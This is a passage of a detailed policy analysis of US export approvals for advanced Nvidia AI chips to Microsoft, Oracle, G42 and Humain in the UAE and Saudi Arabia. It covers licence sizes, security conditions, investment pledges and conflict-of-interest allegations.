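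*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), lists the GB300 at 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit speed gives a TPP of 60,000, or about 12 A100s, and the 8-bit speed gives 40,000, or about 8. IFP argued that the 8-bit figure was the fairer guide in late 2025 because AI companies were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic at scale for training. Microsoft did not explain its own conversion, but on these figures its licences covered roughly 5,000 to 7,500 GB300 GPUs.

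Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) treated the equivalents as real chips and reported that Microsoft could ship more than 60,000, which is 8 to 12 times the actual number. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) slightly understated the increase, reporting that the new chips would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the country. They would add 2.8 times the existing amount, nearly quadrupling the total.

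The approval was small by any measure used for the Gulf deals. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, the approved chips would fill 14 to 21 megawatts of data centre. They total about 300 million TPP, or 38 percent of the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole UAE.

Weak demand is unlikely to explain the small number. Smith told Semafor that Microsoft was about to run out of computing capacity in the UAE when the approvals came. A cloud company seeking more licences has an incentive to say its data centres are full, but Microsoft already had a working business there, unlike the buyers whose sites were still under construction.

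### The $15.2 billion

Microsoft disclosed its licences when it announced a total investment of $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029. It expected to have spent $7.3 billion, nearly half the total, by the end of 2025. That included $1.5 billion for a stake in G42, $4.6 billion for data centres and $1.2 billion for operating costs and the cost of goods sold. It planned to spend another $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029, including $5.5 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure.

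The sum was, in Microsoft's words, "money we're spending in the UAE", so it did nothing to fulfil the Emirati promise to invest in the United States. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reported that the total excluded Stargate UAE, the OpenAI-linked project on the Abu Dhabi campus, and that Microsoft expected further licences within twelve months. Microsoft's building plans therefore assumed approvals that it did not yet have.

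### Oracle's share and the missing billions

On 24 November Oracle (2025) announced a cluster of more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs for its cloud region in Abu Dhabi. It did not say which licence covered them. The most likely candidates are the licences reported in October, because Bloomberg had named Oracle as a recipient less than seven weeks earlier.

The chips that Microsoft and Oracle disclosed seem to be worth much less than several billion dollars. Nvidia publishes no list price for the B300 GPU, but it can be estimated from the price of the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 had 23.6 times the H20's TPP and 5.16 times its TPP per dollar, so it must cost about 4.6 times as much. IFP puts the H20 at $11,500, so a B300 would cost about $53,000.

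At that price, Microsoft's new chips were worth $270 million to $400 million and Oracle's cluster at least $210 million. Together they make up less than a third of $2 billion, about the least that "several billion" could mean. Oracle may have had permission for many more chips than it announced in November, or other American companies may have received licences without announcing them. The official value may also have included servers and networking equipment, which would reduce the number of unannounced chips. Spent entirely on GPUs, $3 billion would buy about 57,000.

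### Why an American operator was easier to approve

A few weeks after Trump's Gulf trip, Lutnick had told Congress that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator", and that the cloud service using the data centre would also have to be American. Sacks had said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. Read literally, Lutnick's condition would have barred G42 from running its own chips, although the reported terms of the May agreement gave it a fifth of the total.

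An American company still needs a licence to send chips to its own data centre in the UAE, because the requirement depends on the destination. But once the chips arrive, the US government has more leverage over an American company than over a foreign one. If BIS suspected that some of Microsoft's chips had gone missing, it could demand records from the company in the United States, fine it or refuse its next licence. Microsoft would be risking far more than its business in Abu Dhabi. BIS can also penalise a foreign company, but punishing one that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs would quickly become a diplomatic dispute.

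Ownership also gives the American company day-to-day control. Its staff can decide who enters the server rooms and who holds administrator accounts, and it can cut off a customer without recovering any hardware. When Nvidia sells chips to G42, the United States has to rely on G42's staff to keep the chips secure and on inspections to catch any failure.

The terms of the licence Microsoft obtained in September 2024 suggest what officials wanted from an operator. According to Axios's sources in *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), Microsoft had to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist. The restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and employees of any organisation headquartered in China, wherever they worked. The licence also banned using the chips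 to train models for people from arms-embargoed countries.

Enforcing such terms requires an operator to find out who owns each customer and what the computing is for, because a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a newly created firm in a third country. Large American cloud companies already have to screen customers against US sanctions lists, so they have staff and systems to build on.

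Microsoft had also spent more than a year preparing these checks with officials. In April 2024 it signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with G42, which set standards for physical security, cybersecurity, technology transfer and customer checks. Despite its name, the agreement was a contract between the two companies. Both governments had advised on it, and Microsoft had consulted members of Congress from both parties. When Microsoft applied for GB300s in 2025, BIS could compare the application with a site and compliance system it already knew.

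Approval was still not automatic. Worries about China had delayed the 2024 licence too, and Microsoft said the 2025 licences required "updated and stringent" safeguards. Neither Microsoft nor the Commerce Department published the new terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials tightened the old conditions or mainly adapted them to newer chips.

Smith wanted other countries to copy the arrangement. In July 2025 he proposed a "trusted cloud" and a "trusted data center" run with American partners, under rules that would also let companies such as G42 qualify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). Smith had an interest in the plan because he sat on G42's board and was president of Microsoft, which would gain from it. A preference for American operators directs much of the revenue from Gulf computing to American firms,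 so they had a reason to support it even if its security benefits were small.

American ownership brought earlier approval, but not obviously for more chips. Pietsch reported on 19 November in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025) that G42 had been approved for up to 35,000 chips. This approval came seven to eleven weeks after Microsoft's and covered about five to seven times as many chips as Microsoft had disclosed.

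### Foreign soil and local customers

The day before Microsoft published its figures, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said of Nvidia's most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". The Associated Press noted that this appeared to contradict sending GB300s to the UAE. Trump was answering a question about China and may not have been thinking of Microsoft. One could argue that the two are consistent because chips owned by Microsoft stay in American hands, but their location still matters.

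The UAE controls the land, electricity and police around an American data centre, and it can give orders to people who live there. Washington could punish Microsoft for obeying such an order but could not easily prevent it. Microsoft said it used its GPUs in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the risk of stolen model weights also remains. American ownership does not protect a data centre from attack either. When Just Security published its analysis in July 2026, Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March.

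Choosing an American operator also does not answer the objection to putting so much computing abroad, because the company could have installed every one of its Abu Dhabi GPUs in the United States instead.

Local customers can also use the chips without owning them, and Oracle built its cluster mainly to serve such customers. Oracle said it would support Abu Dhabi's plan to become the first government to run fully on AI by 2027. NVIDIA listed G42's unit Core42 among the partners in related work for the emirate's Department of Government Enablement. Microsoft said it was working with G42 to support public and private organisations across the UAE. G42 had no licence for chips of its own, but it could take part in projects that ran on American companies' chips.

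A customer that rents chips cannot resell them, and the operator can end the service if it discovers a breach. This helps address the concern that G42 will pass chips to China. It does less to prevent a Chinese company from using the chips remotely, since only licence terms prohibited this in 2025.

Microsoft's 2024 licence restricted Chinese customers. The ban Axios described covered the training of models, but the sources did not say whether the licence also prohibited running finished models for users. Commerce could write the same restrictions into a licence for G42. The argument for Microsoft is that Washington could more easily check its compliance than G42's and punish any violations.

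### What the licences count towards

The chips that Microsoft and Oracle disclosed in late 2025 are part of American companies' share of the May agreement. That share is reportedly up to 400,000 chips a year.

| Chips in the UAE | Quantity stated | Estimated GPUs | Part of the May 2025 total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Biden-era licences | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,800 to 21,500 | No |
| Microsoft, September 2025 licences | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 5,000 to 7,500 | Yes |
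| Oracle, cluster announced in November 2025 | More than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs | More than 4,000 | Probably |

The range for Microsoft's older chips is wide because the company did not say how many of each model it had. If all were H100s or H200s, about 6,800 would match 21,500 A100s.

The disclosed chips from 2025 total between 9,000 and 11,500, or 2 to 3 percent of the American companies' share for one year. If the licences reported in October covered 57,000 GPUs, they would make up 14 percent. In either case, none of the chips would count against G42's allocation of 100,000 a year, because they all belonged to American companies. When Smith spoke to Semafor in November, G42 was still waiting for a decision on its own applications.

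## G42: 35,000 chips under security conditions

G42 was the hardest Gulf buyer for Washington to approve, because it had worked closely with Chinese companies and its chairman held one of the most powerful posts in the UAE government. It had been trying to address American objections since late 2023. By 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorised its first chips under the May agreement, G42 had scrapped its Chinese equipment, taken on Microsoft as a shareholder and accepted American security rules.

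### Chinese partners and a government chairman

Huawei, which the United States had blacklisted, supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. Fortune reported in December 2023 that G42 also owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, and had ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, G42 had partnered with BGI again in March 2023 on the UAE's national genome programme.

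A New York Times investigation made American concerns about G42 public in November 2023. Gordon reported in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (2023) that Biden officials had pressed G42 to cut its Chinese ties and that the CIA had issued a classified report on its chief executive, Peng Xiao. The CIA's director and the commerce secretary were among those who led the talks, according to The Decoder, and officials had raised the possibility of sanctions. Their fears included Chinese access to advanced AI and to Americans' genetic data. In January 2024 the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked Commerce to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, which could have cut the company off from American chips.

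The most serious allegation appeared in the Financial Times in October 2025. *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025) cited six people familiar with American intelligence from 2022, who said that technology from G42 had helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Two of them said the technology had passed through Huawei. G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory", and Huawei called them "entirely untrue". The newspaper found no evidence that the transfer broke any law and could not establish whether G42 knew how China would use the technology.

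The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the report unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Commerce authorised G42's chips 25 days after the story appeared. Officials with access to the intelligence could have known about it for three years, so the publicity may not have changed their view of the company.

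Sheikh Tahnoon, the brother of the UAE's president, is G42's chairman and controlling shareholder. He was also the official responsible for the UAE's national security, which made it harder for Washington to rely on Emirati guarantees. A government that vouches for a private company can investigate and punish it, but here one of the government's own senior officials controlled the company. CSIS also noted that G42 had reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm involved in hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. But a promise from Tahnoon carried unusual weight because he could commit both G42 and a large part of the Emirati state.

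### What G42 gave up

In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware, saying, "We cannot work with both sides." A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, the month before. G42 valued the Chinese equipment it scrapped at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though a representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei equipment. Microsoft wanted the partnership to succeed, but its officials' account is still better evidence than G42's word alone.

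The sale of the Chinese investments is less convincing evidence of a break with China. CSIS cites a Bloomberg report that they went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon oversees, so they remained under the control of G42's chairman. However, Lunate's ownership of the shares would not give a Chinese company access to G42's servers.

G42 was only one part of the Emirati technology industry. The state telecoms company e& continued to work with Huawei, and as of 2021 it owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that was building Microsoft's AI data centres. A senior Emirati strategist told the CSIS researchers that complete separation from China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers.

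Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Brad Smith got a seat on G42's board as part of the deal (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). FDD says the Biden administration had blocked the investment until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment. White House adviser Tarun Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because it displaced Huawei (Lim, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, 2024).

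The companies called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement attached to the investment binding and "first-of-its-kind" (TechAfrica News, 2024). Under its reported terms, G42 could not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needed Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. These were significant limits for a company chaired by a national security adviser. But because the contract was between the two companies, enforcing it fell mainly to Microsoft, which had a large investment in G42 to protect.

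A G42 executive told CSIS that compliance had made the company's services too expensive and was driving customers to competitors with looser rules. It is less clear what G42 had gained from its concessions by the end of 2024. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) says that G42 secured licences to buy Nvidia chips under Biden, whereas CSIS says the approved chips were for a site that Microsoft operated. The two accounts may describe the same chips.

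### The authorisation of 19 November

After Commerce left G42 out of the October 2025 licences, a company spokesperson told Semafor that its "gold-standard" security would prevent diversion to China. G42 said it used only Western hardware and kept its servers physically separate from systems that hackers might use to get in, such as cameras and cooling. It did not allow Chinese nationals to work in its data centres. Semafor pointed out that these measures already met industry standards, so G42 had few obvious improvements to offer. Tahnoon and G42 executives had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to meet Lutnick and other officials.

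Six weeks after the October licences became public, the US Commerce Department changed its position. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The statement does not include the word "each", but it is usually read as giving each company the full amount. "Equivalent" suggests that G42 could use part of its allowance for other chips, perhaps from Nvidia's competitor AMD, but Commerce did not explain how it would convert them.

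At the estimated price of $53,000 per GPU, 35,000 chips would cost about $1.9 billion. Under dollar-for-dollar matching, the UAE would have to invest the same amount in the United States. In its response to the approval, G42 (2025) quoted Xiao promising to "continue to match in the U.S." whatever the company built at home. G42 listed existing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York but did not name any investment made in return for these chips.

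Neither Commerce nor G42 announced a new safeguard between October and November that would explain the decision. They may have agreed on one privately, or the UAE may have offered more investment. The size of the approval looks more like a standard first instalment for both countries than the result of security review alone. Humain was six months old and G42 had years of Chinese partnerships, yet both received the same limit. If officials had based the numbers on each company's risk or ready data-centre space, the limits would probably have differed.

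A limited first instalment can still help security. Commerce could see whether G42 followed the rules with 35,000 chips before allowing it more, and G42 would have a strong reason to follow them while it wanted the next batch. This would justify starting with a small number, but it does not explain why the number was 35,000.

### What the conditions require

Commerce said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the security and reporting requirements. This suggests that they were still working out at least some details when Commerce announced the approvals. G42 therefore had permission to buy chips before anyone outside the negotiations could tell what it had to do to receive them.

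G42 said the chips would operate inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls covering the parts of its data centres that hold American technology. According to G42, the controls restrict who can enter the buildings and log in to the machines, and include staff screening, continuous logging and the separation of regulated systems from others. They draw on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

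According to documents that G42 showed to CSIS in late 2024, the company had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from the NIST catalogue, and it checked its customers' identities, with particular attention to those training the most advanced models. The documents also listed requirements of US export licences, under which G42 had to observe the Entity List restrictions, keep records, undergo inspections and report any violation to BIS. The November conditions may be stricter, but these earlier rules are the best public guide to them.

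Inspections and records should reveal whether chips have gone missing. Staff screening and restricted logins make it harder to steal a model's weights. Customer checks are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips. G42 told Semafor that it also monitored computing loads for signs that a customer was training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. Such monitoring could expose a customer that had lied about its plans, even if its paperwork looked correct.

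The CSIS researchers toured one of G42's data centres and found no evidence against the company's claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards. They doubted that such standards would protect a data centre in either the UAE or the United States from hackers working for a foreign state. G42's employees run the security controls, so they offer little protection against an order from the company's owners.

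In November, G42 described its Regulated Technology Environment as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, although Commerce had not mentioned the environment. The State Department later endorsed it more clearly. In a statement about a meeting on 26 March, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the department called the environment "already operational", recognised G42's progress in building it, and promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

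### The monitoring system described to Congress

On 23 February 2026 G42 announced plans to build a further layer of monitoring, the Assurance Compute Framework. Its central part would be a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that gives everyone involved the same information. The display would continuously show where the regulated chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. G42 also planned to use cryptography to track the chips' work token by token, tokens being the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

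The next day Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the plan to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) quotes him calling it a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who was using G42's clusters. The State Department does not issue export licences, so his praise did not mean BIS had tested the system or accepted it as proof of compliance.

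G42 has not published a technical design, but the purpose of each part is fairly clear. A location check could raise an alarm if a chip left its data centre. A user check could block work from unapproved accounts. If the system reliably recorded how much computing the chips did, an auditor could compare the total with the amount G42 had sold to approved customers. Any large difference would suggest hidden use.

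All of this depends on where the records come from. If the chips produced signed records that G42 could not alter, American officials would have evidence independent of the company. Records from G42's own software would give officials more data, but they would still have to trust G42. Even perfect records would not show whether an approved customer was secretly working for a Chinese company.

The project also moved more slowly than some descriptions implied. The State Department's spring statement said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. A later UAE Embassy page says that G42 "is piloting" it, but then describes real-time tracking as if it were already working. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* goes further in its headline, but none of the official statements shows that American officials were watching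 anything yet.

In *American National Security for Sale*, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee objected to G42's role, arguing that the company could shape security standards to suit its own future purchases. The system is voluntary, which supports their concern. BIS can punish an exporter or buyer that breaks a licence condition, but a company can generally leave a voluntary pilot without penalty. The unpublished November conditions might require similar monitoring, which would leave G42 less free to withdraw than Helberg's description suggests.

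### The first delivery

On 8 May 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba told a technology conference in Washington that the "first batch of advanced chips" had reached the UAE and that more were coming. The UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026) gives neither the quantity nor the recipient. Commerce authorised the chips 188 days after the signing in Abu Dhabi, and the ambassador's announcement came 170 days after that, so slow approval accounts for only about half of the 358-day wait.

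Several things could explain the other half. G42 and BIS may have needed months to settle the conditions, Nvidia had other customers to supply, and war with Iran had disrupted supply chains. The site was not finished either. Al Otaiba said that the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would come online "very soon", so chips delivered in December might have sat unused. If so, G42 lost computing for only part of the delay after November.

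Microsoft had been using Nvidia chips in the UAE for some time before The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) presented the delivery as the first of its kind. Al Otaiba was more likely referring to chips covered by the November authorisation, which he had mentioned in the previous sentence. The South China Morning Post identified them as Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the type used in the GB300.

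G42 was probably the recipient, although the public accounts are not entirely consistent. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* says the chips would support projects tied to G42 and Stargate UAE. Essaid's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* links the shipment to a wider effort that includes a March agreement between Nvidia and another Emirati company, Aleria, but does not say that Aleria received the chips. Tahnoon also chairs Aleria's affiliate, the International Holding Company.

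Xiao had said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, according to TNW. That would take about 70,000 GPUs. G42's allowance would cover all of them if Commerce was counting two-GPU modules, but only half if it was counting single GPUs. This is some evidence that Commerce was counting modules in November, but Xiao may have been including chips that American partners such as Oracle would bring to the campus under their own licences.

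### Comparing 35,000 with 100,000 a year

If G42's 35,000 chips are meant to cover one year, they are 35 percent of the 100,000 a year that the reported May terms implied for the company. The percentage changes if this single authorisation covers a different period.

| Period | Chips implied for G42 at 100,000 a year | 35,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Signing to authorisation, 188 days | 51,500 | 68% |
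| One year | 100,000 | 35% |
| Signing to the July 2026 rule, 421 days | 115,000 | 30% |
| Three years | 300,000 | 12% |

The 68 percent figure compares chips that G42 could start buying in November with chips that it was supposed to have received by then, so it makes the approval look more generous than it was. The 12 percent figure counts only the first authorisation, as if no others would follow. The comparison up to July 2026 is the most useful, because Commerce then allowed G42 to receive chips without individual licences. If G42 had received no other licence by then, it had permission for slightly less than a third of the chips that the reported rate implied. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains that the July permission runs until 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

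The 100,000 was G42's share of a reported maximum, so the shortfall of two-thirds does not mean Washington broke a promise. The size of the May 2026 shipment is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the share that arrived.

### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Four days before Trump returned to office in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons had launched a few months earlier. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later. *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reported that World Liberty confirmed the transaction, and that the two men who signed for the buyer also held senior positions at G42.

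The stake cost $500 million. According to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), the Journal found that $187 million of the first $250 million instalment went to Trump family entities. At least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Senate Banking Democrats say that Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board after the investment.

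A second transaction involved MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also chairs. Shortly before the May 2025 chip agreement, MGX said it would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty. Each USD1 token is supposed to be worth one dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each token and can earn interest on it as long as someone holds the token. The Senate Democrats' report cites a Bloomberg estimate that $2 billion invested at 4 percent would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

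Senate Banking Democrats list the May agreement and G42's November authorisation among ten actions that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty purchase. They say the actions together raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the purchase "corruption, plain and simple", according to *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026).

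World Liberty told the two ABC News reporters that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the transaction, and that any claimed connection to chip policy was "100% false". The White House counsel, David Warrington, said the president was not involved in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties. A White House spokeswoman said there was no conflict of interest because Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children. Bruggeman and Brennan noted that a blind trust would typically have an independent trustee. When Democrats raised the purchase at the February hearing, Helberg replied that the UAE had obtained nothing it would otherwise have been denied, because the United States wanted to export AI chips.

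The purchase, its timing and MGX's use of the stablecoin are established. The account of how the money was divided rests on documents that the Journal reviewed. There is no public evidence that either transaction changed a decision about chips, and TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct against any party. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told ABC News that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but that there was "no way to know". This uncertainty is a reason for conflict-of-interest rules, which apply without proof that a payment influenced a decision.

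The licensing record does not settle whether the money influenced US chip policy. If it was meant to buy chips for G42, approval was slow, since Commerce excluded the company in October and then gave it the same limit as Humain. But any influence could have come earlier, when negotiators raised the proposed UAE total from 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 despite objections inside the government. Some versions of the accusation also exaggerate the change in policy. Bruggeman and Brennan write that the Biden administration declined to give the UAE the chips, but that administration had licensed advanced Nvidia chips for Microsoft's site there. The Senate Democrats' list includes the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a change that helped dozens of countries besides the UAE.

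The Senate Banking Committee published a letter asking Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the government's foreign-investment committee had reviewed the World Liberty purchase for national security risks. The controversy returned in July 2026, when Commerce said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. Warren responded by calling for Lutnick to testify, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

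## Humain: from 600,000 announced chips to 35,000 authorised

Humain was six months old when Commerce gave it the same chip limit as G42. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs the company, launched it on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump announced a series of deals in Riyadh. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, had worked for the Saudi state oil company Aramco and run the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile.

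### The first 18,000 chips

On 13 May NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would build Saudi data centres of up to 500 megawatts, using "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs over five years. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. The announcement did not mention that the chips needed an American licence. On the same day, Nvidia's competitor AMD (2025) announced that it and Humain planned to invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of computing, spread between Saudi Arabia and the United States. AMD's announcement listed export regulations among the risks.

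Some press coverage treated delivery as settled. Rogelberg (2025) wrote in *Nvidia's huge deal with AI startup Humain* that Humain "will receive" the 18,000 chips, and quoted an analyst who said the deal put Saudi Arabia at the "front of the line".

Nvidia's larger figures, 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, are hard to reconcile. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, 500 megawatts would run 175,000 GPUs, and at the higher estimate of 500,000 per gigawatt, it would run 250,000. Humain could buy several hundred thousand over five years and stay within 500 megawatts if it retired older chips along the way, but Nvidia did not say this was the plan. The figure of 18,000 was firmer because Nvidia specified the product and its place in the schedule, and it equals exactly 250 of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets.

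### Saudi approval in August

On 25 August 2025 Amin told Bloomberg that Humain had begun building its first data centres and had local regulatory approval to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). Humain could not receive the chips on that approval alone, because a Saudi regulator cannot waive the US licence requirement, which binds the exporter.

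Amin said the purchase still depended on "the approval of the US government". He described the remaining steps, which took another 86 days, as "formalities that we are going to start going through very, very soon".

Amin's use of the word "start" bears on who caused the delay. He spoke 104 days after Nvidia's announcement, and Commerce authorised the chips 190 days after it. Taken literally, his remark means that more than half of the wait had passed before Humain began the American process. One of Humain's suppliers could already have applied, since the exporter files the application, but BIS could not finish a review without information and assurances from the buyer.

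Humain did not yet have much space for the chips either. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025) reported that the company was building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam, each with an initial capacity of up to 100 megawatts, and that both would open in the second quarter of 2026. A licence in the summer of 2025 would have come well before they were ready.

### What Washington asked for

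American worries about Saudi Arabia also centred on China, though Humain had no record like G42's. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, reported that some security experts pointed to the kingdom's defence technology agreements with China. Saudi companies were also using Chinese AI. Aramco, which now owns 49 percent of Humain according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), had spoken openly about running models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This shows how ordinary Chinese technology is in the Saudi economy, although running a Chinese model does not give China any chips.

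In late October 2025 Amin said Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I will never do that." The promise was much easier for Humain to make than for G42, which had Chinese equipment to scrap. TechChannel News' *US set to approve first advanced AI chip sales* reports that Riyadh had also assured Washington it would restrict dealings with Beijing over AI chips. The head of a Saudi AI investment fund had publicly offered to divest from China if the United States asked.

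The fullest account of the talks is *Buying a brain*, an article in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla. Negotiators discussed where Humain would store the chips, what network they would join and which staff could access them. The United States ruled out Chinese equipment in the data centres and wanted a way to supervise how the chips ran. Saudi Arabia accepted safeguards but rejected anything it thought would compromise its technological sovereignty. The magazine has reason to present the Saudi government as having stood firm, and the article does not say which American demands the kingdom refused.

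Al Majalla also reports that Washington became more willing to approve licences after Riyadh submitted a full operational plan for the chips, with a level of detail "previously lacking". Together with Amin's remark in August, this is good evidence that some of the delay came from the Saudi side, since reviewers need to know how a company will run a data centre to judge the risk of chips being diverted from it.

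The assurances made public deal mainly with hardware. Keeping Huawei out of the building makes it harder for a Chinese supplier to install a means of spying on it, but does not stop a Chinese company from renting the chips. That risk depended on the terms of the licence, which Bloomberg's sources would not describe, Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

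### The crown prince's visit and the investment pledge

Saudi Arabia made its own commitment in May, when the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced that the kingdom would invest $600 billion in the United States. When the crown prince visited Washington on 18 November, for the first time since 2018, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) put the commitment at "almost $1 trillion".

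The crown prince had been vaguer. Michael Ratney, a former US ambassador to Saudi Arabia, compared the two versions in CSIS's *Saudi Arabia’s Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump*. The crown prince said the visit's agreements were worth nearly $1 trillion in "real investment and real opportunity", a total that includes opportunities that may not become investments, and he gave no time frame. Ratney called the result a "trillion-dollar soundbite".

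The kingdom would struggle to pay such a sum quickly. The Middle East Institute put Saudi Arabia's expected economic output for 2025 at about $1.25 trillion and the Public Investment Fund's assets at about $1 trillion. The fund was already reducing some of its foreign holdings to pay for domestic projects while oil prices were low. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* counts $270 billion of agreements signed at an investment forum during the visit, and cites media estimates of $557 billion for everything announced, little more than half of the pledge.

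No official has publicly described Saudi investment as a condition for the chips. In the UAE's case, by contrast, an American official told Bloomberg that the first approval followed plans for reciprocal investment. Just Security likewise reports pressure over investment pledges only in the Emirati case. The Saudi pledge also doesn't appear to match the chips dollar for dollar. It rose by almost $400 billion, more than 200 times the estimated $1.9 billion price of 35,000 GPUs.

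The investment and the chips were still part of one negotiation between the two governments. EnterpriseAM reported that when the crown prince raised the pledge, he cited the kingdom's "huge demand" for computing power and its wish to buy American chips. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Saudi Crown Prince says $1tn US investment pledge fits kingdom's business strategy*, reported the crown prince's explanation that the money served Saudi Arabia's long-term business plans. Ratney wrote that Trump cared mostly about Saudi recognition of Israel and Saudi investment during the visit. If so, Trump had a reason to approve the chip sales, whether or not a written agreement tied them to the investment.

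Humain's approval was probably also delayed by the wait for an agreement between governments, and the date of a state visit probably decided when that agreement was ready. The UAE had a government agreement on AI in May 2025 and received the first licence under it about four months later. Saudi Arabia and the United States signed theirs only during the November visit, and Commerce authorised Humain's chips the day after the White House announced it. The White House called it an AI memorandum of understanding, and it is probably the document described in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). Hawkins reported that the approvals for both Gulf companies fell under such bilateral deals, which included terms against diversion and had taken months to negotiate.

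### Comparing 35,000 with 18,000 and 600,000

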